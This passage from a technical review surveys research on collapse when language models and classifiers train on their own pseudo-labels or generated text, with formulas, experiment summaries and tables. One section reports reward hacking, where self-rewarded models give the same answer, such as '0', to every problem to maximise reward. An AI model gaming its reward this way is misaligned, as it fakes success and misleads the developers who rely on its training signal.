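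Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the case where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability of the correct one and n the number of samples. The chance that the vote misses the more probable answer is at most

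e^(−2n(ρ − 1/2)²)

Taking more samples makes the vote more reliably right if ρ is 0.6, but more reliably wrong if ρ is 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model generally can't detect the second case without outside information, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### The same push as entropy minimization

The resemblance to classifiers is clearest in a slightly softer version of the reward, in which each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze this version for a single problem. In the notation used earlier for classifiers, the expected changes to the logits are

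- for agreement, Δz_i = η p_i (p_i − Σ p_j²)
- for entropy, Δz_i = η p_i (log p_i + H)

For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, an agreement step with η = 1 raises the logit of the more likely answer by 0.048 and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The entropy step in the earlier example changed each logit by 0.097. Like the entropy step, the agreement step is zero when the answers are tied or when one has probability 1, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It is largest when the more likely answer has a probability of 0.79, which is close to where the entropy step is largest.

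A majority vote is harsher than this because the second most common answer gets no reward, however close the vote. GRPO also amplifies the last disagreements, so if 31 of 32 solutions agree, the other gets an advantage of −5.6.

In a language model, as in Tent, all problems share the same weights, so an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Both formulas leave this out, because they treat the logits for a problem as if they could move freely.

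### Rise and fall over 17,000 problems

In their main experiment, mentioned above, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight solutions each, so one pass through the data took roughly 270 steps. They then varied the main settings to test whether the fall in accuracy depended on tuning.

- **Solutions per vote.** With 32 solutions, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass. Larger votes are statistically more reliable, but they also strengthen whichever answer leads.
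- **Size of each update.** When the researchers split the 64 problems into separate updates of one problem each, the model collapsed within 20 steps. The later updates in such a round use solutions and votes from a model that has already changed.
- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how random the samples are. Higher temperatures delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
- **KL penalty.** A small penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

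Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning can delay collapse but not prevent it.

That conclusion fits most of their results, though a finite number of sweeps, mostly on one model, can't establish that collapse is inevitable. One of the five intrinsic rewards they tried, self-certainty, stayed stable whatever the number of samples but hardly improved the model. Other base models lasted for very different lengths of time, and runs on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse. Some rewards for confidence failed differently, producing very short or repetitive solutions.

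To see what happens to individual problems, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 rounds each. These runs rewarded confidence, measured as the average log probability of a solution's tokens, instead of agreement. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model became more confident in its most likely answer, but whether that answer was correct didn't change. In the other three runs, the answer went from wrong to correct twice and from correct to wrong once.

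Those three exceptions depended on which solutions the model was most confident in. In the two that improved, the most confident of the eight samples was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong. In the one that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between correct and wrong.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained the model on six other problems, one at a time, for which the most confident sample was mostly wrong. They then tested it on the two problems that had improved before. Surprisingly, both again went from wrong to correct. Training that strengthened errors on one problem had improved the answers to another, so rewarding wrong answers doesn't necessarily make the whole model worse, at least in short runs.

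### Why accuracy ends up falling

Training that sharpens the model toward its initially most common answer on each problem does not by itself explain the fall in accuracy. For example, a model might answer one problem correctly 40% of the time, with the correct answer its most common one, and a second problem correctly 30% of the time, with a wrong answer more common. Its average accuracy on single samples is 35%. After complete sharpening, it always solves the first problem and never the second, so its accuracy rises to 50%.

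Complete sharpening would bring a model's accuracy to that of its initial majority votes. This is often an improvement, as on AIME 2024, where majority votes were initially 37% accurate and single samples 12.9%. It can lower accuracy on a set where most of the leading answers are wrong. But sharpening can't explain a model that first improves and then falls below its starting accuracy on the same benchmark. That requires the leading answers to get worse, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen.

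Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 16 problems per step and 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on three competition sets that it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy peaked at about twice that of the starting model. When it trained on DAPO, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the decline began before the model had gone through the data once.

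When accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. Its solutions were nearly random text followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every problem. A model trained on true answers kept improving slowly past the point where the self-rewarded model declined.

Giving the same answer to every question is the extreme case of the reward hacking that Ding describes, and it earns the maximum reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every math problem. Solving every problem correctly would earn the same reward, but the model would have to learn the mathematics to do it.

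This is the language-model counterpart of a classifier that predicts one class for every picture. The single-problem theory doesn't account for it because it leaves out how training on one problem affects the others. On any one problem, "0" might start with almost no probability and never lead the vote. But an update that makes "0" more likely on one problem may also make it slightly more likely on thousands of others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Once "0" leads the vote on some of those problems, the vote-based reward reinforces it.

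Shafayat and colleagues suspected that models are more likely to take this shortcut on harder problems. They kept only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or by how strongly its samples agreed. The model trained on these problems for three passes without the sudden rise in reward. Choosing problems by agreement needs no labels, but it removes the hard problems, from which a model has the most to learn.

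In another experiment, all the votes came from the starting model and were stored before training. Training on these stored answers was much more stable than training on fresh votes and reached about the same accuracy. When the stored answers differ from problem to problem, a model can no longer earn a perfect reward by answering "0" to every problem. The stored votes still contain the starting model's mistakes, but further training can't add new ones.

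He and colleagues got a very different result from fixed rewards. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems just once, scored them by majority vote, and updated the model 1,024 times on those same solutions. The majority-vote reward reached 1, but accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had their model write new solutions at every step, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, fixing the labels helps only when the solutions come from a recent version of the model.

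### When correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can hide much of the damage, as the two-problem example suggests. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows individual problems through TTRL training and compares how often the model's samples were correct at the start and end.

Across three models and two benchmarks, they found that the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made them more consistent on those. The losses varied widely between models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%.

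The correct answers took time to disappear. Early in training, when the majority answer often changed from one step to the next, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples on MATH-500 were correct. Once the votes had settled, only 3.3% were. That is close to the 0.03 in the worked example, though the 3.3% is an average over problems and the example follows a single one.

Lin and colleagues describe the change as irreversible because problems that got worse rarely recovered. A correct answer that appears in 3% of samples almost never wins a vote, and it gets a reward of zero when it does appear.

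However, the Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it supposedly got worse at more than half of the problems. If its accuracy on all of those problems had fallen to zero, its overall accuracy couldn't have exceeded 46.2%, even if it had solved every other problem every time. So it must still have solved many of those problems some of the time, unless the two measurements used quite different samples. Zuo and colleagues also reached 61.6% with the same model on the same benchmark, so the run that Lin and colleagues analyzed may have gone worse than usual.

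In these experiments, majority answers began to change less often before accuracy visibly declined. This slowdown can serve as a warning, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But it also happens when a model settles on the right answer, so it shows when the model is settling on an answer but not whether that answer is wrong.

Lin and colleagues use it to decide when to intervene. Their method reduces rewards while votes are unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers that make up at least a quarter of the samples, and skips some updates on problems that were once contested but now have a clear winner. This raised the Llama model's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2%. The share of problems on which the model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

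### What exploration can and cannot save

A more general remedy is exploration, meaning any addition to the training that keeps the answers varied. Hwang and Hwang ask how strong it has to be. In their simplest case, a model chooses among n answers, gets the agreement reward, and also feels a pull of strength c toward giving every answer the same probability. They find three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, one answer ends up dominating. It is almost always the one that led at the start.
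- If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), all answers end up equally likely, so the model is guessing.
- In between, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. In the middle regime, holding back a weak leader takes less pull than holding back a strong one. If a leader starts at 0.2 and the other nine answers are equally likely, any pull above 0.18 keeps it from dominating. If it starts at 0.4, the pull has to exceed 0.27. Exploration therefore works best early, before the votes have settled.

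This kind of exploration, however strong, can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. It treats all answers alike, so two answers with equal probability would receive identical updates and stay equal. The correct answer would have to become as probable as the wrong one before it could overtake it, so their order never changes. In the worked example, exploration might keep the correct answer at 0.3, but it would never raise it above the wrong answer at 0.4.

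This result holds for exact updates on a single problem. In practice, random votes and the weights that problems share can both change the order of the answers. In one of Hwang and Hwang's experiments with a language model, the leading answer changed for some questions after they had collapsed. But neither effect favors the correct answer. To favor it reliably, training needs information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as an external check.

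Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers in TTRL. If N of the G samples share an answer, each of those samples gets an extra reward of −c log(N/G). When all samples but one agree, the vote gives the majority an advantage of 1, and the bonus gives the remaining sample an advantage of c log(G − 1). The remaining sample therefore gets the higher total reward if c is above 1 / log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

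They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples, and left out problems already close to 95% at the start.

Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. With c = 0.6, at most 1.9% did. The same bonus failed when the researchers added it after GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division enlarges the vote's reward in nearly unanimous groups but leaves a bonus added later unchanged. When added after the division, the bonus had to be about two to four times as strong to prevent collapse.

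Preventing collapse in this sense did not make the model's typical answer better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| At least one of 32 samples correct | – | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| A separate model picks from 32 samples | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

Ordinary TTRL raised single-sample accuracy to 48.1%, close to the 50% that complete sharpening would give on problems chosen this way. By the frozen-model standard, the model had not collapsed on that measure. But when a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 new solutions, the untrained model did better than either trained one, so TTRL had made the model's additional answers less useful.

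## Do stronger pretraining and larger size prevent collapse?

The language models in those experiments were fairly small, and some had no training beyond predicting text, so bigger and better-trained models might resist collapse better. Better training often delays collapse but doesn't reliably prevent it. There is little evidence on size, but so far it suggests that larger models collapse sooner. In both of He and colleagues' direct comparisons, the larger model collapsed first.

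### What the argument assumes

A better model gets more answers right, so fewer of its pseudo-labels are wrong. Its confidence should also be a better guide to correctness, so a method that strengthens confident answers will mostly strengthen correct ones. Since the model already does the task fairly well, it should need only small updates, which limits how far it can drift.

This argument treats accuracy, well-placed confidence and parameter count (the number of weights) as the same thing. Suppose two models of the same size each answer every problem in a set correctly in 40% of samples. On each problem, the first model gives no single wrong answer in more than 5% of samples, while the second gives the same wrong answer in 50%. With enough samples per vote, the most common answer is right for the first model and wrong for the second. Sharpening then pushes the first model toward 100% accuracy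 and the second toward zero.

He et al. call this match between a model's initial confidence and its correctness the "model prior", and they argue that it determines when the model collapses.

However, a high share of correct votes isn't always necessary to avoid collapse. One experiment used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which the most common of its 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes was correct, yet the model had improved on two competition sets and had not collapsed. This was a mild test, though, because ordinary runs on 32 problems were also stable.

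### How long different models last

To compare priors, He and colleagues measured the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They also trained each model for one pass through the 17,000 DAPO problems, using the true answers to assign rewards, and recorded how much its AIME 2024 accuracy improved.

Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted those gains at least as well as a common alternative, a model's chance of getting at least one of 256 samples right minus its single-sample accuracy.

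A faster version of the test updates the model after every problem, which makes it collapse sooner. In that version, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The researchers estimate that the runs took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

This makes the Model Collapse Step a low-compute way to choose a model for further training, but it is weaker evidence about why models collapse. The sample is only seven models, and in the fast version they form two clusters, so a strong correlation could mostly reflect the gap between the clusters. Explaining a late collapse by a strong prior is also circular if the late collapse is the evidence for the strong prior. A better test would measure, before training, how often each model's most common answer is correct,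 and then check whether that predicts the collapse step.

The same researchers compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with versions that developers had trained further on worked examples.

| Model | Further training | Result with majority-vote rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning examples | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
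| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Collapse by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Worked examples | Early improvement, later collapse |

Further training helped in both families, but a wider comparison of 11 models shows that the kind of training matters. Among the Qwen models, a version specialized in math was also stable, but the general instruction-tuned version collapsed as early as the base model, reaching a majority-vote reward of 1 by about step 180. All the Llama versions eventually collapsed, and the instruction-tuned one lasted longest.

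He et al. describe the difference between the families as architectural. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Qwen and Llama models also differ in training data, and the Qwen models in the table have 1.5 billion parameters while the Llama models have 8 billion.

The comparison between Qwen generations comes closest to testing pretraining alone. Qwen3-1.7B-Base changed more gradually than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers suggest that better-calibrated confidence is a likely reason.

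A model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems in four runs, each with a different reward for confidence. In the best run, accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. All four runs then stalled or declined, and accuracy with the self-certainty reward fell to 9.3% by step 200. The model's solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 700 and 1,100 by step 100, because shorter solutions earned higher confidence scores. When the reward came from testing the programs instead, solutions stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

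The two studies differ in subject, kind of reward and number of samples, so it isn't clear which difference made the model unstable. Self-certainty was the most stable reward in the math experiments, but it led to the steepest decline here. The strength of a prior therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, task and reward, and a developer can't assume that success in one run will carry over to a new task.

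### Confident but wrong

The base models in the table started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner. He et al. don't think entropy determines the outcome. In Ding's explanation, a model's initial confidence does matter, whether or not its answers are right.

Ding's simplest model has many problems, each with two possible answers. Each problem has its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts all the answers in the same direction, as a general preference for a certain number would. An agreement reward pushes hardest when the leading answer has a probability of 0.79, so a small shared preference grows while the leading answers' probabilities are below 0.79 and fades once they are above it.

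The number of problems matters because the two kinds of parameter learn at different speeds. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one gets a signal from every problem. A larger set keeps the individual problems undecided for longer, which gives the shared preference more time to take over. The model starts giving every problem the same answer when N exceeds roughly

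N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, F is the initial push on a problem, and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. If the leading answers start at a probability of 0.6, F is 0.048 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.70. If they start at 0.7, F is 0.084 and the logarithm is 0.14. Other things being equal, the more confident model can train on about five times as many problems before it collapses.

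This formula does not use the correct answers. A model that is confidently wrong about many problems is safe from giving the same answer to all of them, but it keeps its mistakes, and sharpening makes them harder to reverse. So confidence might prevent the extreme collapse even when it is misplaced, but sharpening is useful only when the model is confident in correct answers.

Ding's simulations agree with the formula, and a small transformer collapsed less when it started with lower entropy. But the guarantee that a confident model never collapses holds only in the simple model. In a real network, training also changes how strongly the problems affect one another, so starting with low entropy may not prevent collapse.

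### Better-trained text models against their frozen copies

None of this shows directly whether better training keeps a model performing better than its frozen copy. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared adapted and frozen copies of XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a multilingual text model, and of a version with extra training for robustness. The two models are the same size and learned question answering from the same dataset. The researchers adapted both without labels through sequences of seven or eleven tasks, which included questions with typing and speech-recognition errors, trivia, and questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

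The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over six task orders. SAR is a stabilized form of entropy minimization that Niu and colleagues proposed for image classifiers.

| Method | Plain model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Tent | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| CoTTA | 39.1 | 53.9 |
| SAR | 52.1 | 55.3 |
| CTTA-T | 55.9 | 59.4 |

Extra training reduced the damage from five of the six existing methods. Tent, for example, lowered the plain model's score by 27 points and the robust model's by 15. With SAR, the drop grew from 2.1 to 3.2 points. All six methods still left the robust model below its frozen copy on average.

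The protection was also unreliable, which the averages don't show. The frozen robust model scores 59.9% on one set of eleven tasks in any order. With Tent, it scored 55.9% in one order, where it appears to have mostly avoided collapse, but only 23.1% in another. The plain model with Tent scored 8.3% in the first order and 19.7% in the second.

Liu and colleagues' own method, CTTA-T, stayed slightly more accurate than the frozen model in both cases. It uses a slowly changing teacher and keeps restoring a random part of the teacher's weights to their original values. Without the restoration, accuracy was 47.6% for the plain model and 55.7% for the robust one, both below their frozen copies, so even the better-trained model needed partial resets.

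### Strong image networks can still collapse

Press and colleagues ran EATA, the method that had kept ResNet-50 above its frozen accuracy, on nine image networks. Six were convolutional networks, the older design, which ResNet-50 also uses, and three were transformers, the design behind most language models. The table shows some of the results, in percent, on the medium and hard levels of their long benchmark.

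| Network | Medium, frozen | Medium, EATA | Hard, frozen | Hard, EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Best convolutional network on the medium level | 47.8 | 58.5 | 15.6 | 36.3 |
| Standard vision transformer | 42.0 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| MaxViT transformer | 45.1 | 47.1 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Swin transformer | 33.2 | 35.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

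The standard vision transformer got worse with EATA despite its high frozen accuracy. On the medium level, EATA more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered the transformer's accuracy below that of its frozen copy, even though the transformer started at more than twice ResNet-50's accuracy. On the hard level, all three transformers fell below their frozen copies. But EATA also improved a convolutional network that started above every transformer on the medium level, so these results don't show that strong networks are more fragile.

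Normalization may explain some of the difference. Recomputing batch statistics on the test data, without any training, raises ResNet-50 well above its frozen accuracy, so entropy training would have to undo that whole gain before the network did worse than its frozen copy. The standard vision transformer and language models don't use batch statistics, so they don't get this gain.

The transformer's problem was that damage built up as it adapted. With the same network, EATA looked safe on the older, shorter benchmark, where its accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 40.1% for the frozen copy. On the longer benchmark, a stronger penalty for moving the weights didn't stabilize the network. Periodic resets raised its accuracy on the medium level to 50.2%, so it could benefit from adaptation as long as the changes didn't accumulate.

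### Why the larger language models collapsed first

He et al. compared two pairs of base models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same series. They trained all four on the DAPO problems with majority-vote rewards. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable considerably longer than Qwen3-4B. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with additional math pretraining, stayed stable about 40 steps longer than OctoThinker-8B, or roughly 2,600 problems at their usual batch size.

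They suggest that a larger model's extra capacity makes it more sensitive to noise in the rewards, so it moves faster toward a useless solution. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

One is that the settings may suit the smaller model better, because the researchers chose them in experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model of the first pair. They did not vary the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, from its default of 10⁻⁶. The same learning rate can change a large network's behavior more than a small one's. To rule this out, researchers would have to tune the learning rate for each size, or compare the models after their outputs had moved equally far from the original ones.

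A larger model might also just learn faster, reaching both its peak and its collapse in fewer steps. Its peak could still be higher. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues applied TTRL to two Qwen2.5-Math models on one small competition set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 48.9% and the 7-billion-parameter model at 68.1%, which were 11.6 and 17.3 points above the accuracy of their respective initial majority votes. A developer who stops early might therefore prefer the larger model even if it would collapse sooner.

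Ding's theory doesn't predict the size result without a further assumption. If larger models start out more confident, they should take longer to collapse. They would collapse sooner only if training on one problem affected their answers to other problems more strongly (a larger λ in the formula). That is possible, since larger models often generalize better, but these experiments didn't measure it.

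Work on still larger models suggests that collapse depends heavily on the training recipe. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced training on self-certainty and extended it to Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. With the original recipe, training collapsed almost at once. Even before the first update, the 7-billion-parameter model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Training ran smoothly after the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and increased the number of samples per problem to 16.

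All three settings changed together, so it's impossible to tell which one mattered. The lower learning rate doesn't prevent collapse in general, because Qwen3-4B collapsed at that same learning rate under majority voting. The result does show that poor training settings can cause an early collapse in a large model and that better ones can prevent it, though the larger models might still collapse later.

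These 14-billion-parameter models are the largest in any of the comparisons. The two direct tests of size use models of at most 8 billion parameters. A trend based on two pairs of models that small is weak evidence of how systems many times larger would behave.

### Size and training on synthetic text

More evidence that extra capacity can make errors worse comes from research on model collapse, in the sense of training new models on the output of older ones. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyze a linear model that learns from a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than input features, its error on real data is approximately

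σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input features, σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic and true labels, leaving noise aside. Adding data shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. The error therefore levels off near the second term, and Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse even when only 1% of the data is synthetic. But the second term is proportional to p², so cutting the synthetic share from 10% to 1% makes it a hundred times smaller, and it may then be too small to matter in practice.

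A second analysis examines the effect of size by approximating a neural network of adjustable width. Poor synthetic data generally harms a larger network more, because a larger network fits the data's errors more closely. Once the network is large relative to the number of training examples, making it larger can reduce the harm.

To check this with small language models, the researchers had a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters write a large set of children's stories, then trained models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters only on those stories. They tested the trained models on stories from the original kind of dataset, which larger language models had written. The larger models predicted the test stories better when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, but the smaller models did better with more than 30 billion.

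This somewhat supports the idea that larger models are more sensitive to a noisy training signal. But each model trained from scratch on text that another model had written in advance, so there was no closed loop, and the largest model was less than twice the size of the smallest. Because of the crossover, the answer also depends on the amount of training, and the results at 10 billion tokens alone would suggest that size helps.

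### Size and forgetting

A larger model could resist collapse and still forget, or the reverse. He and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but they trained and tested them only on math. Their comparisons can't show which happens, because forgetting would appear in abilities that the training leaves out.

They do cite earlier research that linked forgetting to how far fine-tuning moves a model's outputs from the original's. In their own runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems. It was about twice that after the same number of steps on a more varied set of 512 problems. It is still unknown whether a larger model moves less for the same improvement. Testing this would require training models of several sizes to the same gain on a new task and then testing the models' old abilities.

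## What changes when a model writes its own training text?

A classifier's predictions don't affect which picture it sees next. If a wildlife camera in a foggy wood labels a fox "cat", that doesn't change which animal walks past next. But a language model in a closed loop trains only on text it wrote, so each update changes the text it learns from next.

Majority-vote training falls between adapting a classifier at test time and training a language model on its own text. The model writes the solutions and supplies the labels, but the problems come from a fixed set. When a model trains at test time on text it generated, even the input depends on its earlier updates. This makes language models more vulnerable to collapse than classifiers, at least when they write for a long time without reading anything from outside.

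### Damage over a long stream

Luo and colleagues measured the effect on streams of 128K tokens, where K is 1,024. Each stream starts with 8K tokens from a book. The model then writes 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and takes one training step on each. At 15 points, the researchers pause the stream and test the model on a later passage from the same book. They then restore the weights and attention window so the test passages never influence what the model writes.

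Most of the models use TTT-E2E, which updates only some layers in the last quarter of the network. Their original training included updates of this kind, so their starting weights are suited to such updates.

Keeping the updates added 3.01 nats of loss at 125 million parameters, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion, compared with a control that reads its own generated text but discards the updates. By the end, the 760-million-parameter model gave the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 7,600, compared with 1 in 19 for the control.

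The harm doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was harmed least, but that may have nothing to do with its size. It was a ready-made release with a different training history from the two smaller models, which Luo and colleagues trained themselves.

The damage also took time to appear. The two copies stayed close over the first 16K tokens, the length at which earlier tests of TTT-E2E had stopped. A short test would have missed the problem, as one did with ETA on images.

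To test whether TTT-E2E itself was the cause, the researchers used Adam, a standard optimizer, to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, training on its own text added 1.231 nats of loss, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 2.35. The control's weights didn't change in this test, so it was effectively a frozen model. On this measure, the adapting copy had collapsed. At 10⁻⁵ the added loss was 0.026 nats and the interval included zero, so it's unclear whether the training did any harm.

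When the training text came from people, the lower learning rate reduced loss by 0.139 nats and the higher one by 0.168, so the lower rate kept most of the benefit. But when Luo and colleagues shrank every update of the 125-million-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size, the benefit from human text fell by more than half and about a third of the harm remained.

### Letting a frozen model do the writing

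Generated text might be poor training material whichever model writes it. To test this, the researchers had a frozen copy of the starting model write every chunk and trained a separate copy on them. The second copy still trained on 105 chunks of generated text, but its updates could no longer affect later chunks.

This removed 98.3% of the harm at 125 million parameters and 98.8% at 760 million. The remaining 0.052 and 0.073 nats are small, but both intervals exclude zero, so synthetic text itself seems to do slight harm.

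A separate run with the smallest model also measured how far the weights moved, as a percentage of their original length as a vector.

| Training after the opening text | Final loss (nats) | Distance moved | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, updates kept | 6.51 | 0.86% | 99% |
| Own text, updates discarded | 3.68 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Text from a frozen copy | 3.75 | 1.39% | 1% |
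| Human text | 3.32 | 1.76% | – |

The model that learned from human text moved twice as far as the first model and ended up best, so moving too far does not explain the damage. A penalty on distance would have held back the useful learning more than the harmful learning. Press and colleagues saw something similar in a classifier, whose weights grew noticeably only after its accuracy had collapsed.

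### What the degraded text does to another model

Using a frozen writer breaks the loop but also changes the text, so it can't show what happens once the text has degraded. To test that, Luo and colleagues recorded the text from a closed loop and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books. The model first read the recording without updating. Then, from the same starting state, it read the same tokens and kept its updates.

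Reading the text without updating raised the loss on human text by 1.606 nats over the control. Reading and updating raised it by 3.874 nats, so the updates added 2.268. The effect of reading comes through attention and should fade as the text leaves the model's 8,192-token window, but the updates stay in the weights. At 3 billion parameters, the updates added 0.193 nats, and they raised the average loss for every book.

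The receiving model hadn't written any of this text, so degraded text can harm a model even without a loop. Together with the frozen-writer result, this suggests that the loop matters mainly because it produces degraded text.

The harm was also very uneven. In a more detailed replay, the researchers took passages from 24 recorded streams and gave each to three receiving models. For passages from the start of the streams, the updates did an average of 0.044 nats of harm, with a median of 0.042. For the latest passages, the average was 0.751 but the median was only 0.006. All twelve cases of late harm above 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 streams. A developer who tested five of those 24 streams at random would have a 36% chance of missing all four.

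### The cost of a single update

The third control isolates the effect of one update. Two copies of the model start with identical weights and attention and process the same generated chunk, but only one keeps its update. Both then predict the next human passage. The table shows how much loss the update added, in nats, depending on what came earlier in the stream.

| Earlier training | Chunk 1 | Chunk 33 | Chunk 65 | Chunk 97 |
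|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, updates kept | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| Own text, updates discarded | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Text from a frozen copy | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first update does about the same harm in all three cases. In the closed loop, the harm from a single update then grows eighteenfold. On average, each update still made its own chunk easier to predict, so the harm doesn't show up in the training loss, just as it doesn't show up in entropy for classifiers. Both the model and its text have changed by chunk 97, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

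The approximation that Xu and colleagues used for prompts helps explain the harm if we replace the prompt with the generated chunk and the answer with the human passage. When earlier updates had been discarded, the gradients from generated and human text were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.005. After a closed loop, the cosine was −0.093, so learning the generated text had begun to work against predicting human text. The gradients from two human passages still had a cosine of +0.481 after the closed loop.

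The approximation also ranked individual updates fairly well by the harm they did, with a rank correlation of 0.70 after a closed loop. But calculating it requires human text that the model hasn't just trained on. Settlement, the safeguard that Luo and colleagues propose, also requires such text.

### Why the text becomes narrower

Training on your own samples might seem harmless on average, and in one idealized case it is. If a model samples x from its full distribution p, the average gradient of the log probability is

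Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. A very small training step on such text therefore moves the weights nowhere on average.

In their main runs, Luo and colleagues used top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, here 95%, and drops the rest. If A is the set of remaining tokens and p(A) is their total probability, the average gradient becomes ∇log p(A). Each step then tends to shift probability toward tokens already likely to be chosen. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the third never appears in the training text, and training tends to make it rarer. This is a form of sharpening, although nothing in the procedure rewards confidence.

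Sampling from the full distribution cut the added loss at the end of the stream from 3.01 to 1.45 nats. But at that point the loss was rising faster than with top-p sampling, so a longer stream might have erased the difference. Truncation makes the damage worse, but the damage also occurs without it. The zero average applies only to tiny steps in a fixed context. Real steps are larger and random, so chance repetitions can build up. A penalty on repeated tokens worked better than full sampling, leaving 0.88 nats of added loss, which had almost stopped growing.

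### How often human text has to arrive

Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human text and trained the model on both. The table orders the results by the longest unbroken run of model-written chunks.

| Longest run of own chunks | Share of human chunks | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31%, evenly spaced | 0.069 |
| 4 | 20%, evenly spaced | 0.081 |
| 8 | 10%, evenly spaced | 0.439 |
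| 12 | 31%, bunched | 0.716 |
| 17 | 5%, evenly spaced | 1.028 |
| 105 | None | 1.186 |

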